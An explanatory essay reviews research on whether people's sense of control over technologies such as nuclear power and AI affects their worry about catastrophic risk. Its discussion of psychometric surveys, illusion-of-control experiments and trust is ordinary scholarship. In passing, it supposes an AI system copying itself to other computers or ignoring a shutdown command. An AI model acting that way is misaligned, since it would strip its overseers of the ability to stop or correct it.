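# Does the sense of control over a technology affect how much people worry about its catastrophic risks?

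## Worry, catastrophe and the kinds of control

Since the 1970s, researchers who study risk perception, or how dangerous people judge things to be, have tried to explain why some technologies frighten people out of proportion to their death tolls. Lack of control is one of their standard explanations. It is less clear whether it also explains worry about catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of an event that kills or harms very large numbers of people at once, up to human extinction. Artificial intelligence is the main current case, and nuclear and biological technology are older comparisons.

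A link between control and worry could have several explanations. Lack of control may itself make people worry. It may instead reflect another concern, such as distrust of the people in charge or the number of possible deaths. Or people may consider control when they judge how dangerous a technology is. Someone who thinks nobody could stop a runaway AI system has good reason to think it dangerous.

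The usual example is that many people feel more nervous as airline passengers than as drivers, who control the vehicle, even though flying kills far fewer people per mile. In *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024) asked 1,070 American online workers and students in Germany and the Netherlands about 33 hazards, which did not include AI. For personal control, 1 meant "much less than I would like" and 4 meant "just the right amount". Car travel averaged 3.52 and commercial flying 3.00, so people felt a greater lack of control when flying. Yet they rated car travel as the greater risk, at 3.88 out of 7 against 3.27. The risk question was about the respondent's whole country, which may be why the ratings don't reflect people's nervousness about flying.

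### What studies measure as "worry"

Researchers use "worry" to mean at least three different things. Perceived risk is how dangerous a person judges something to be, usually given as a rating or a probability. Dread is gut fear, which researchers measure separately. Support for restrictions is wanting governments to ban, slow or license a technology. A person can think an AI catastrophe very unlikely, feel no fear of it, and still want strict rules because so much is at stake. Someone else can be very afraid of AI but oppose strict rules because they expect rival countries to ignore them.

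Perceived control can change how afraid people are even when the physical hazard stays the same. Clark and Wohl (2021), in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*, describe an experiment in which patients with panic disorder breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can bring on intense anxiety. The experimenters gave patients a dial and told them it could reduce the gas. The dial had no effect on the gas, but having it significantly reduced patients' panic symptoms and anxiety. This is good evidence that believing one has control affects fear, but weaker evidence that it does so independently of perceived danger, because a patient who trusts the dial also has reason to think the gas less threatening.

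A milder version of the pattern appears in people without a disorder. Fielder and colleagues (2025) had adults play a game of stopping a wheel and report how much control and stress they felt. Feeling more in control was associated with less stress in both studies (standardised coefficients of −0.13 among 473 people and −0.33 among 201), even after accounting for how hard the players found the game.

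### Four kinds of control

"Control" is even vaguer than "worry". It helps to distinguish four kinds of control, because a person may have one and lack the others.

| Kind of control | Meaning | AI example | Nuclear example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volition | Whether a person chooses to face a risk | Deciding whether to use a chatbot | Deciding whether to live near a reactor |
| Personal control | A person's belief that their own actions can change the outcome once they face the risk | Believing that careful checking will catch a chatbot's errors | Believing that a prompt evacuation will protect one's family after a leak |
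| Institutional control | The belief that governments, companies or experts can and will keep a technology in check | Believing that regulators would keep a dangerous model off the market | Believing that inspectors will shut an unsafe plant |
| Technical controllability | Whether anyone at all can stop, contain or correct the technology | Whether engineers could shut down an AI system that had copied itself to other computers | Whether operators can halt a chain reaction, or anyone can recall a missile after launch |

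Technical controllability is a property of the technology, but surveys can measure only what people believe about it. It also differs from institutional control, since a reactor with an excellent shutdown system may have a negligent operator, and a conscientious AI company may build a system that it does not know how to stop.

The phrase "loss of control" adds another ambiguity in writing about AI. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) find that most authors use it for a failure of human oversight to constrain an AI system, and that few define control. They define control more broadly, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, control depends on who holds it and at what level, so one group can be in control of a situation in which another has lost it. For example, a company might direct its AI systems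 as it wishes while the public has no say over what those systems do. Someone who tells a pollster that they fear "losing control of AI" could mean that a company will fail to control its own systems or that the public will have no say over them.

### Why a global catastrophe is different

People have some personal control over most everyday hazards. A driver can slow down, and a smoker can quit. But individuals have almost no control over a global catastrophe. Someone who refuses to use a chatbot still lives in a world where other people build and run advanced AI, and a private citizen can do very little on the day of a nuclear war to change its course. People seem to know this. In the survey by Pauer and colleagues, nuclear weapons had the lowest personal control rating of all 33 hazards, at 1.79. Climate change was rated 2.01 and asteroid impacts 2.03, while smoking was rated 3.89, almost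 "just the right amount".

If nearly everybody has almost no personal control over an AI catastrophe, differences in personal control cannot explain much of why some people worry about one and others do not. At most, they could help explain why people worry more about catastrophes than about other hazards, and the ratings do not fit even that explanation well. Respondents rated their personal control over climate change and asteroids almost equally, but they rated the risk from climate change at 6.02, the highest of all, and the risk from asteroids at 3.92, close to the average for the whole list. Smoking ranked third on risk, at 5.53, even though people felt they had a lot of control over it. Presumably most respondents think an asteroid is unlikely to hit and know that smoking kills a great many people.

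Beliefs about institutions and about the technology itself still vary a good deal between people, and are more likely to explain differences in worry. Pauer and colleagues found that people relied slightly more on trust in the authorities when they lacked personal control. The standardised link between trust and perceived risk was −0.13 among ratings with low personal control and −0.10 among those with high control. They had not planned this analysis in advance, and the difference disappeared for hazards that people seldom encounter, which would include a global catastrophe.

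### Choosing a risk and controlling its outcome

In *Unpacking perceived control in risk perception*, Nordgren, van der Pligt and van Harreveld (2007) separated volition from personal control, which researchers had long combined under "perceived control", and found that the two have opposite effects. Across three studies, control over the outcome lowered perceived risk, while having chosen the exposure raised it. They attribute the increase to anticipated regret, because people who choose a risky activity can foresee blaming themselves if it goes badly, which makes the risk seem greater.

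The result is hard to reconcile with the common claim that people fear risks more when others impose them. *Consumers' evaluation of volition, control, anticipated regret, and perceived food health risk* (2015) offers some support from outside the laboratory for the distinction between volition and control. In a field experiment at a vegetable market in Nairobi, 152 shoppers learned about a stall selling kale grown and handled to high safety standards, and bid their own money to upgrade to it. Another 100 shoppers bought ordinary kale. Volition and control were related in both groups. Among the bidders, perceived risk was related to both volition and anticipated regret, whereas control was related to perceived risk but not to anticipated regret. This is roughly what one would expect if regret is tied to choosing to face a risk and has little to do with managing it afterwards.

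Findings about kale may not apply to extinction risks. If regret explains the effect of volition, the effect depends on the person having made a decision they could later regret. A programmer who joins an AI company has made such a decision, and perhaps a voter who backed a nuclear programme has too. Most people have made no comparable decision about either technology, so the effect of volition should be weak for them in both directions.

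### The illusion of control and optimism about oneself

People may also feel control that they do not have. Langer named this phenomenon in *The Illusion of Control* (1975) and defined it as an expectation of personal success higher than the objective odds warrant. Langer proposed that people become overconfident in games of pure chance when those games include features of skilled activities, such as choice, competition and familiarity.

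In the best-known of the experiments, office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets, which were cards with pictures of football players. Langer let 27 workers choose their card and gave another 26 a card matching one that a chooser had picked. Shortly before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back. The choosers asked for $8.67 on average and the others for $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning.

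However, the price a worker asks for a card doesn't necessarily show how likely they think it is to win. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control*, point out that the worker may like the player on the chosen card, or may expect to feel terrible if it wins after the sale (anticipated regret again). They ran 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 participants. In the first, people either chose three numbers from one to six or received three at random, then rated their chance of winning on a nine-point scale. Choosers averaged 5.49 and the rest 5.45. Insensitive measures don't explain the null results, because choosers did bet more than the others (25 cents versus 20) when some numbers really had better odds. When the odds were equal, both groups bet 18 cents.

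Choosing did appear to have an effect when participants estimated the chance that their box, one of several, held a prize. With three boxes, choosers gave their own box a 35.6% chance and non-choosers gave theirs 32.1%. But 76% of participants in that experiment gave their box exactly the chance it would have if all the boxes were equally likely, and the effect came from a minority who favoured one box over the others. In the last two experiments, the team also took estimates before any choice. Clark and Wohl find the results convincing evidence that people already had a favourite and that choosing only let them take it.

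Kühberger and colleagues had already failed to reproduce Langer's result in four experiments in 1995, according to *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), a post on a statistics blog. However, *Recent developments in the experimental investigation of the illusion of control*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many experiments), reports a fairly large average effect of 0.62. It covers several supposed causes of the illusion, so it can be right overall even if choice alone has very little effect. Clark and Wohl similarly argue that real lottery players pick birthdays and avoid runs like 1-2-3-4-5-6 because they already believe that some numbers are special. The illusion is therefore probably real for some people in some settings, but a trivial choice is a poor way to produce it. These findings don't show how believing in one's control affects fear.

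Driving is the standard everyday example. Doğan asked 307 drivers to judge the risk to themselves as drivers and as passengers. Their judgments differed between the two roles, which Doğan attributed to an illusion of control. Part of the difference may reflect real control, since only the driver can brake.

The same belief helps explain why people often think that bad events will happen to somebody else, a tendency psychologists call the optimistic bias. Klein and Helweg-Larsen (2002), in *Perceived Control and the Optimistic Bias*, pooled 27 samples and found that people who perceived more control over an event were also more optimistic about escaping it. The size of the link varied with nationality, student status and how researchers measured the bias. A 2020 study by Chan and Feldman, listed in FORRT's replication atlas under *Why it won't happen to me*, repeated a 1984 experiment on comparative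 risk and found the bias again, though it was weaker.

In their review *Do Moderators of the Optimistic Bias Affect Personal or Target Risk Estimates*, Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd report that perceived control mainly changes people's estimates of their own risk, not their estimates of other people's. A confident driver can expect to avoid the crashes that other drivers have, but nobody can expect to survive human extinction. Someone with a remote farm and a full cellar may expect to outlast a nuclear war, but as the catastrophe gets larger, a person's own risk converges with everyone else's. Findings about drivers and smokers are therefore hard to apply to catastrophic risk.

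### Three ways to study the link

Researchers can test whether control affects worry in three main ways. The first is to compare hazards and see whether people find the ones they feel least able to control the most dangerous. This shows which features go together but is weak evidence of cause, because hazards differ in many ways at once. In the classic studies, for example, dread and catastrophic potential fall on the same dimension, as *Risk Perception in Poland* notes. The second is to compare different people's views of a single hazard. This holds the death toll constant, but fear may lead people to conclude that things are out of control, or a general distrust of authority may produce both attitudes. The third is to change perceived control in an experiment, assigning people to conditions at random. Only this design can show directly that control affects worry, and only if the experimenter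 changes nothing else that matters.

Control can seem a major or a minor source of worry, depending on whether the analysis compares hazards or people. The averages that Pauer and colleagues published for 33 hazards give a correlation of about −0.5 between personal control and perceived risk. Across people, using each person's average over all the hazards, the correlation is only −0.11.

Fielder and colleagues warn that experiments intended to change how much control people have tend to change how difficult or predictable the task is as well. In *Sense of Agency and Risk-Taking* (Imaizumi, 2026), adding a delay between an action and its result made participants more uncertain and less willing to take risks, but did not change their sense of being the one in charge. An experimenter who had measured only risk-taking might well have attributed the change to control. Experiments can be designed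 to avoid such problems. The second of three experiments in *Out of control mortality matters* used prompts that separated the controllability of a risk of death from the risk itself, though the outcome was a choice between a healthy and an unhealthy snack. This separation is harder to make with AI. Telling participants that engineers can always switch a system off gives them more reason to feel that someone is in control, but it also describes a less dangerous system.

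## The view that lack of control itself makes people worry

On this view, being unable to influence a danger is frightening in itself. If two technologies were equally likely to kill the same number of people, people would worry more about the one they felt powerless over. The idea came from research on which risks people accept, and much of the evidence for it comes from surveys that Decision Research, an Oregon research group, ran in the 1970s and 1980s.

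### Starr's comparison of skiing and food preservatives

Researchers can find out which risks a society accepts by surveying people or by analysing recorded statistics (Otway and Cohen, 1975, *Revealed Preferences*). In 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr used statistics, assuming that a society finds a nearly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of each activity by trial and error. Past deaths and benefits would then show which risks people accept.

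According to *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, Starr concluded that acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people will accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. Starr also concluded that, if the benefit is the same, people will accept risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities such as skiing than from involuntary hazards such as food preservatives.

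Starr was writing about volition, but the comparison could equally be evidence about personal control, because a skier both chooses to ski and can slow down or turn, while someone eating preserved food can do little about the preservatives. The comparison is not direct evidence about worry, though. People may accept a risk that frightens them because they enjoy the activity, and may tolerate another only because they have never heard of it.

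### How the 1978 survey worked

Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and two colleagues doubted Starr's assumptions and asked people directly. In 1978 they published the answers of 76 people from the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to questions about 30 activities and technologies, including vaccinations, bicycles, handguns and nuclear power. Researchers now call this approach the psychometric paradigm. People rate many hazards on many characteristics, and the researchers look for patterns in the ratings.

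In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the survey with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013, keeping the original wording as far as they could. Some participants ranked the 30 items by the risk of dying from them. They gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the rest against it, so a 20 meant twice as risky. Others did the same for benefits. Everyone then said how much safer each item would have to become for its risk to be acceptable, or how much riskier it could become and still be acceptable.

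Finally, everyone rated each item from 1 to 7 on nine characteristics:

- whether people take on the risk voluntarily
- how soon it causes death or injury
- how well the people exposed to it know the risk
- how well science knows the risk
- how much control a person has over it
- how new it is
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or dread it
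- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

Participants rated control by judging how far someone exposed to the risk could "by personal skill or diligence, avoid death or serious injury". This question covers only personal control, so someone could give nuclear power the lowest score because they thought nobody could control reactors, or because they trusted the operators completely but had no part in running the plant themselves.

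### From nine ratings to two factors

The researchers averaged the answers, which gave each hazard nine ratings. Many of these ratings overlapped. For example, people who called a risk voluntary usually also called it controllable and well known. Factor analysis replaces overlapping ratings with a few composite scores, called factors. In its basic form, the first factor is the weighted sum of the ratings that accounts for as much of the variation between hazards as possible. The second accounts for as much as possible of the remaining variation and is uncorrelated with the first. With two factors, researchers can plot each hazard as a point on a map.

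A characteristic's "loading" is its correlation with a factor, and the square of the loading is the share of the characteristic's variation that the factor accounts for. In the 1978 data, control had a loading of −0.83 on the first factor and −0.24 on the second, so the first factor accounted for about 69% of the variation in control and the second for about 6%.

These loadings don't fit well with the usual account of the research, in which lack of control is part of dread. The first factor in 1978, which researchers later called "unknown risk", combined lack of control with novelty, poor knowledge and involuntary exposure. The second, later called "dread risk", consisted mainly of the likelihood that a mishap would be fatal, which had a loading of 0.91. The dread rating itself loaded about equally on both factors. So in the original survey, people's sense of control was more closely related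 to how unfamiliar a hazard was than to how deadly it was.

In a later study of 81 hazards and 18 characteristics, control became part of the dread factor. The study produced the well-known map in *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987). Hazards high on the dread factor are uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal, involuntary, unfair to those who bear the risk and threatening to future generations. Hazards high on the unknown factor are new, invisible, slow to show their effects and poorly understood. Nuclear war is at the far end of dread, while reactor accidents, radioactive waste and DNA technology are high on both factors.

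Control probably moved for several reasons. The longer list added hazards such as nerve gas accidents and nuclear war, which are both disastrous and beyond an individual's power. Several of the new characteristics were about catastrophe, and factor analysis gives more weight to a theme when more of the questions are about it. The control question may also have changed. *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits* (Gregory and Mendelsohn, 1993), whose re-analysis left control out, quotes the version from another survey by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, which covered 90 hazards and also used 18 characteristics. That version asked whether "proper action" can reduce the likelihood or number of deaths. This could include action by a government or an engineer, so the question mixes personal control with institutional control and technical controllability.

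But these changes cannot be the whole explanation. Fox-Glassman and Weber used the original 30 items and nine characteristics, and in their data control loaded −0.88 on dread and only −0.34 on unknown risk. Attitudes may have changed since 1978, or the two samples may have differed. Fox-Glassman and Weber warn that both samples were too small for a quantitative comparison.

### Lay people and experts

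The strongest evidence for the psychometric approach is that people's risk ratings reflect much more than death tolls. In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein compared risk rankings by members of the League of Women Voters, students, members of a business and professional club, and experts. League members and students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 items, while the club members ranked it eighth and the experts twentieth.

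The experts' ratings followed annual deaths so closely that the researchers concluded experts treated risk and annual deaths as the same thing. The experts' ratings were not related to any of the nine characteristics. Lay people's ratings were only moderately related to annual deaths, but the researchers could predict the League members' and students' ratings "almost perfectly" from dread, the likelihood that a mishap would be fatal, and people's own estimates of deaths in a normal year and in a disastrous one.

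This mattered because it gave regulators a reason to take public fears seriously. Lay people got the death toll wrong, but they also cared about qualities of a hazard that the death toll leaves out. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) includes control among these qualities. But the near-perfect prediction did not use the control rating.

### Control barely predicts perceived risk

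If lack of control makes hazards seem more dangerous, the control ratings should correlate with the risk ratings. In the 1978 survey they hardly did. Fox-Glassman and Weber give the correlation as −0.04 for control and 0.08 for voluntariness.

Slovic and colleagues later published a fuller set of correlations, based on 95 lay people's ratings of the same 30 items. In the table below, the first column of figures compares hazards by their average ratings. The other two columns compare people who rated the same hazard.

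| Characteristic | Correlation with perceived risk across hazards | Across people, average for the 30 hazards | Across people, nuclear power only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood that a mishap is fatal | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Dread | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Catastrophic potential | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Controllability | −0.07 | −0.09 | −0.14 |
| Voluntariness | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.20 |

People who thought nuclear power less controllable rated it as slightly riskier, but the correlation of −0.14 accounts for only about 2% of the variation in their ratings. The 2013 averages that Fox-Glassman and Weber published give a similar correlation between control and perceived risk across the 30 items, about −0.16, but it shrinks to about −0.01 when nuclear power is excluded.

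A defender of this view could reply that people mostly agree about how controllable a given hazard is. If everyone thinks nuclear power is uncontrollable, differences in perceived control cannot explain why some people worry about it more than others, even if the lack of control frightens them all. Slovic and colleagues make this general point about comparisons between people, and add that careless answers also weaken such correlations. But this agreement does not explain the result across hazards, because average ratings of control varied widely, from 2.19 for nuclear power to 5.62 for alcohol in 2013.

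A better reply is that controllable activities often kill many people. Smoking, driving and handguns all score above average on control, and people know that they are deadly. Their death tolls could hide a real effect of control, so a fair test would compare hazards with similar tolls. Fox-Glassman and Weber came closest to this with a regression that held the other eight characteristics constant. Each extra point of controllability went with 14.7 more points of perceived risk, the opposite of what the view implies. I would not put much weight on that figure, because the regression had nine overlapping characteristics and only 30 hazards, and did not include death tolls.

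Pauer and colleagues found a stronger correlation across hazards, which seems to support this view better. However, they asked whether people had as much control as they would like, and people may want more control over a hazard because they already think it is dangerous. Their list also included nuclear weapons and climate change, which are much larger threats than most of the 30 items from 1978.

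### Control does predict dread

The evidence for this view is stronger for dread than for perceived risk. In the 2013 data, control and dread correlated at −0.70 across the 30 items. People felt little control over nuclear power, surgery and commercial flying, and rated all three high on dread. They felt a lot of control over bicycles, swimming and home appliances, and rated those low.

Uncontrollable hazards also tend to be catastrophic and deadly, which could explain the dread even if lack of control had no effect. But in a rough check using Fox-Glassman and Weber's published correlations, the correlation between control and dread is still about −0.68 with catastrophic potential and likelihood of death held constant.

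Surgery and railways illustrate why. Participants thought a mishap was about equally likely to be fatal in both cases (4.65 for surgery and 4.81 for railways), and they thought railways were far more likely to kill many people at once (5.08 against 2.28). Yet they dreaded surgery much more (4.58 against 2.47) and felt less control over it (2.71 against 3.52). But surgery also involves pain and being cut open. With only 30 items, a few such cases can strongly affect the correlation.

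*Facts vs. Fears* also compares nuclear power with diagnostic X-rays. Both involve radiation, but people dread nuclear power more than almost any other technology and often underestimate the risks of X-rays. Slovic and colleagues suggest that the association with nuclear weapons makes nuclear power seem uncontrollable, lethal and potentially catastrophic. This fits the view, but lack of control can't be enough to cause dread by itself, because in 2013 X-rays scored only 2.49 for dread even though their control score of 3.52 was well below the average of 4.32.

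Another weakness of the ratings as evidence about fear is that participants judged whether people in general had learned to live with a hazard or dreaded it, rather than reporting their own fear. Participants might have inferred that people must dread nuclear power because it is so hard to control, in which case the correlation would partly reflect a shared belief about what causes fear.

### Why helplessness might be frightening

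A plausible explanation is that fear prepares people to act. A driver who sees ice ahead can act on the fear by braking, and it goes once the danger has passed. A passenger who sees the same ice can only be afraid and hope that the driver has noticed it.

Control may also let people put off worrying. People who are confident they can respond to a problem have a reason to stop thinking about it until it appears, which people who could not respond don't have. This explanation is consistent with the experiment in which panic patients became calmer when they had a dial that did nothing.

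But helplessness could also make people worry less. A person who can do nothing about a danger may decide there is no point in thinking about it. The psychometric surveys cannot show which reaction is more common, because they measured ratings at a single moment and not how often people thought about a hazard.

Slovic and colleagues offer a different mechanism, in which people treat an accident as a signal about future accidents. Their main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. It caused no immediate deaths, and Slovic and colleagues expected few if any later deaths from cancer. Even so, it led to stricter regulation, higher construction costs and less use of reactors around the world. They argue that the accident raised fears that the technology was not understood well enough to be under control.

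To test the idea, researchers asked 21 women to rate ten imaginary accidents. Some had familiar causes, such as a bus that skidded on ice and killed 27 people. Others could be signs of a wider problem, such as a steering failure in a new model of car that killed three. The women's ratings of grief and suffering rose with the number of deaths, but their ratings of how worried they would be over the next few days did not. They expected to worry more about accidents that suggested safety controls had broken down and similar accidents could happen elsewhere.

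In a second study, 78 students imagined a small accident that killed one or two people for each of 30 hazards, and rated how strong a warning it would be. These ratings correlated at 0.92 with a combination of the dread and unknown factors. So people find such an accident most ominous when the technology is both dreaded and poorly understood.

These results show that evidence of poor control can be alarming even when few people die. They are weaker evidence that lack of control is frightening in itself. A steering fault in a new model makes further crashes more likely, so someone who cared only about the chance of future deaths would worry about it too.

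### How "outrage" became advice for risk managers

Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, turned this research into practical advice in the 1980s. His formula was "risk = hazard + outrage", where hazard is the harm a technical expert would estimate and outrage is everything else about the situation that upsets people. Many of his outrage factors come straight from the psychometric surveys, including whether people chose the risk, whether they dread it, and whether they or somebody else controls it. Others concern fairness, trust and whether the organisation responds to complaints.

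On this view, a chemical company cannot calm its neighbours just by telling them how small the risk is. Sandman advised companies to share control, for example by giving a panel of residents a real say in how the company monitors its plant. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* gives journalists a similar list of factors that raise fear. It uses vaccines as an example because they are human-made, they threaten children and state laws impose them. But such lists are a poor guide to how risky people will think a particular hazard is. Participants in the 2013 survey felt less control over vaccinations than over most of the 30 items, but gave them a risk score of 20, among the lowest.

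Sharing control may be good advice even if lack of control is not what frightens people. Residents who can inspect a plant learn more about it, may come to trust the company, and may find faults the company then has to fix. Outrage also includes anger, so if residents stop protesting once they have a seat on the panel, that may be because they no longer feel ignored, and they could be just as afraid of a leak as before.

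### What the view predicts about AI

Psychometric researchers would expect people to dread AI if they see it as new, poorly understood and beyond their influence. AI would then sit near nuclear reactors and DNA technology on Slovic's map, where even small accidents should cause great alarm. If an AI system ignored a shutdown command for an hour and hurt nobody, the public might react more strongly than to a familiar software fault that killed several people. However, that reaction would not show that lack of control itself makes people worry, because the incident would also be evidence that a worse one could happen.

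A more distinctive prediction is that control reduces worry even when the perceived danger stays the same. Suppose two groups believe an AI catastrophe is equally likely and would be equally deadly, but only one has a real say over how companies use AI. If lack of control itself causes worry, the group with a say should worry less. If people worry less only when they also think a catastrophe has become less likely, then control affects their worry through their judgment of the danger.

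The results from 1978 and 2013 suggest that any effect of lacking control is more likely to appear in dread than in perceived risk. A survey that measures only how likely people think an AI catastrophe is could therefore miss it. Researchers would also need to ask respondents how afraid they themselves are, rather than how people in general feel.

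## The view that control stands in for other concerns

People tend to have more control over risks that they choose, enjoy and mostly bear themselves. A skier picks the slope, enjoys the run and endangers only themselves. Someone who lives beside a chemical plant may gain nothing from it and may distrust the company that runs it. If the neighbour worries more than the skier, lack of control is only one possible reason. Some researchers think worry depends mostly on the other differences, and that control predicts worry only because it tends to vary with them.

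To test this, researchers use regression, which estimates how much each characteristic adds to a prediction when the others stay the same.

### Why involuntary risks seem worse

Gregory and Mendelsohn ran such regressions on ratings that 175 people gave 90 hazards in 1978 and 1979. They dropped six hazards that risk managers don't normally deal with, such as terrorism and warfare, and averaged the ratings for each of the other 84. They then predicted dread and perceived risk from nine measures. Six were characteristics of the hazard: involuntary exposure, unfairness, newness, immediacy, catastrophic potential and threat to future generations. The other three were expected deaths per year, economic benefits and personal pleasure. The nine measures together explained 75% of the variation in dread between hazards and 82% of the variation in perceived risk.

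When involuntary exposure was the only predictor, hazards one standard deviation more involuntary scored on average 0.39 standard deviations higher on dread. With the other eight measures in the regression, this standardised coefficient was −0.03. For perceived risk, it fell from 0.20 to −0.01.

The coefficient shrinks because involuntary exposure was getting credit for the measures that go with it. For standardised measures,

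coefficient alone = coefficient in the full regression + borrowed part.

Involuntary exposure had a correlation of 0.39 with dread, but its coefficient in the full regression was −0.03. The other measures accounted for the remaining 0.42, and so for all of the apparent effect. This figure is the sum of each other measure's coefficient multiplied by its correlation with involuntary exposure. Gregory and Mendelsohn suggest that involuntary exposure is a proxy for concerns such as unfairness or a lack of personal benefit. The strongest predictor in the full regression was threat to future generations, with coefficients of 0.45 for dread and 0.69 for perceived risk.

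This doesn't prove that choice is irrelevant. If people think a risk is unfair because they never chose it, then lack of choice would cause dread through unfairness, yet its coefficient would still fall to zero once the regression included unfairness. Benefits raise the same problem, since people who can choose their risks will mostly choose ones they enjoy. Threat to future generations is harder to explain this way, because radioactive waste would threaten people in the year 3000 just as much if everyone alive today had agreed to produce it.

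The study also provides little evidence about control itself. Gregory and Mendelsohn left out the control ratings because they wanted to find factors a risk manager could change. They thought beliefs about control depended mainly on the type of hazard, such as cars or nuclear plants, though they accepted that control probably affects perceived risk. Since volition and control can have opposite effects on perceived risk, a result for one may not hold for the other. On the other hand, the rough check on control and dread in the 2013 survey didn't account for benefits or threats to future generations, which mattered more than catastrophic potential in Gregory and Mendelsohn's regression.

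Control may also influence how much other characteristics matter. Gregory and Mendelsohn found that catastrophic potential affected perceived risk for technologies, but not for consumer products or activities. They suggest this could be because ordinary citizens have less control over technologies, or because the products and activities studied differed too little in catastrophic potential to show an effect.

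Psychometric researchers could accept most of this. They use factor analysis to combine overlapping characteristics, including control, without claiming that each has its own effect. But then a high score on the dread factor is no evidence that lack of control is what frightens people.

### Averages and individuals

Most psychometric results compare average ratings, which can be misleading about individuals. Suppose Ann, Ben, Cara and Dan each rate three hazards from 1 to 7, first for control and then for risk.

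| | Hazard A (control, risk) | Hazard B (control, risk) | Hazard C (control, risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 7, 3 | 5, 5 | 3, 7 |
| Ben | 7, 1 | 5, 3 | 3, 5 |
| Cara | 5, 3 | 3, 5 | 1, 7 |
| Dan | 5, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Average** | **6, 2** | **4, 4** | **2, 6** |

Across the three hazards, average control and average risk ratings have a correlation of −1, so hazards that seem less controllable also seem riskier. But within each hazard, the correlation between people's control and risk ratings is zero. For Hazard A, Ann and Ben feel more control than Cara and Dan, yet each pair gives one risk rating of 3 and one of 1. It would therefore be a mistake to infer from the averages that people who feel less control over Hazard A find it riskier. Statisticians call this mistake the ecological fallacy.

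Real ratings show a less extreme version of the pattern. Marris, Langford and O'Riordan (1996), in *Integrating Sociological and Psychological Approaches to Public Perceptions of Environmental Risks*, interviewed 131 residents of Norwich, England, about 13 hazards, asking about involuntary exposure but not about control. When the ratings were averaged for each hazard, involuntary exposure and riskiness correlated at 0.49 across the hazards. Among people rating the same hazard, the correlation averaged about 0.12, ranging from −0.07 for sunbathing to 0.27 for mugging. It was 0.19 for nuclear power and 0.21 for genetic engineering.

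Involuntary exposure was more closely related to whether people found a risk acceptable. The correlation within hazards averaged about 0.23 and was 0.41 for genetic engineering. People may therefore object to a risk that others impose on them without thinking it especially large. Lack of choice is also hard to separate from unfairness. Across the 13 hazards, the average ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.96, and Marris and colleagues suspect that the questions measured the same thing.

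The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg, the best-known critic of the psychometric approach, wrote in 1996 that its high explanatory power "is really mostly a function of aggregation". He had used nine psychometric ratings to predict the perceived risk of each of 36 hazards separately. On average, the ratings explained only 22% of the variation between people.

Willis, DeKay and colleagues (2005), in *Aggregate, Disaggregate, and Hybrid Analyses of Ecological Risk Perceptions*, reply that such critics stopped averaging and, at the same time, switched from comparing hazards to comparing people. In the invented example, the switch alone explains the different result. Ann gives control ratings of 7, 5 and 3 and risk ratings of 3, 5 and 7, so her own ratings have a correlation of −1 without any averaging. Ben, Cara and Dan each have a correlation of −1 too.

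Several studies support this reply, at least in part:

- Kraus and Slovic asked 96 people to judge 32 unnamed hazards from descriptions of seven characteristics. The characteristics explained a median of 94% of the variation in average ratings across six technologies, and still explained a median of 69% for individuals. This probably overstates their importance, because participants had little else to go on.
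- Barnett and Breakwell averaged each person's ratings over eight hazards and then compared people. Their predictors explained only 10% of the variation for voluntary hazards and 30% for involuntary ones, so averaging doesn't guarantee impressive results.
- In the Norwich data, the typical correlation between riskiness and a characteristic fell from 0.53 to 0.28 when researchers compared hazards separately for each person. Averaging had therefore strengthened the relationships, but it hadn't created them.

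Comparisons between hazards are reasonable evidence about why people find nuclear power more worrying than bicycles, but poor evidence about why one person worries more than another about nuclear power or AI.

This defence of the method does little to show that control matters. In their first study, Willis and colleagues had 125 people rate 83 environmental hazards, including on how far governments could reduce them. This rating and another of how hard the hazard was to regulate formed a "controllability" factor, which is closer to institutional than personal control. Hazards that people thought governments could control more easily also seemed slightly riskier to them, with a coefficient of 0.06, compared with 0.57 for harm to humans and 0.38 for harm to ecosystems. This link could arise if people think governments can do most about industrial pollution, which they also consider very dangerous.

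### Trust in the people in charge

Most people cannot inspect a reactor or test an AI model, so they rely on others to do it. Their worry may depend more on whether they trust those people than on their own lack of control. A patient about to be anaesthetised will have no control during surgery, but may feel fairly calm because they trust the surgeon.

Pauer and colleagues also asked respondents how much confidence they had in the authorities regulating each of the survey's 33 hazards. Respondents were slightly more satisfied with their control over social media than over surgery (3.59 against 3.26). But they had much more confidence in the authorities regulating surgery (5.11 out of 7 against 2.77), and rated surgery as the smaller risk (3.20 against 4.39).

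Across all 33 hazards, the published averages for perceived risk correlate at about −0.73 with those for trust and −0.53 with those for control. In a rough check, the correlation for control shrinks to about −0.23 after allowing for trust, while the correlation for trust is still about −0.62 after allowing for control. Much of the link between control and perceived risk across hazards could therefore be due to trust.

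Control plays a larger part in individual ratings. Pauer and colleagues put trust and control into a single model that allowed for differences between people and between hazards, and found standardised coefficients of −0.14 for trust and −0.11 for control. Trust doesn't replace control at the individual level, and neither has a large effect.

It is also unclear whether distrust makes a hazard seem risky or perceived risk causes distrust. Respondents gave climate change the highest risk rating and the lowest trust rating, perhaps because they had watched authorities fail to stop it. Siegrist (2021) concludes in the review *Trust and Risk Perception* that the importance of trust varies by hazard and by group, and that most studies are surveys, which provide little evidence about cause.

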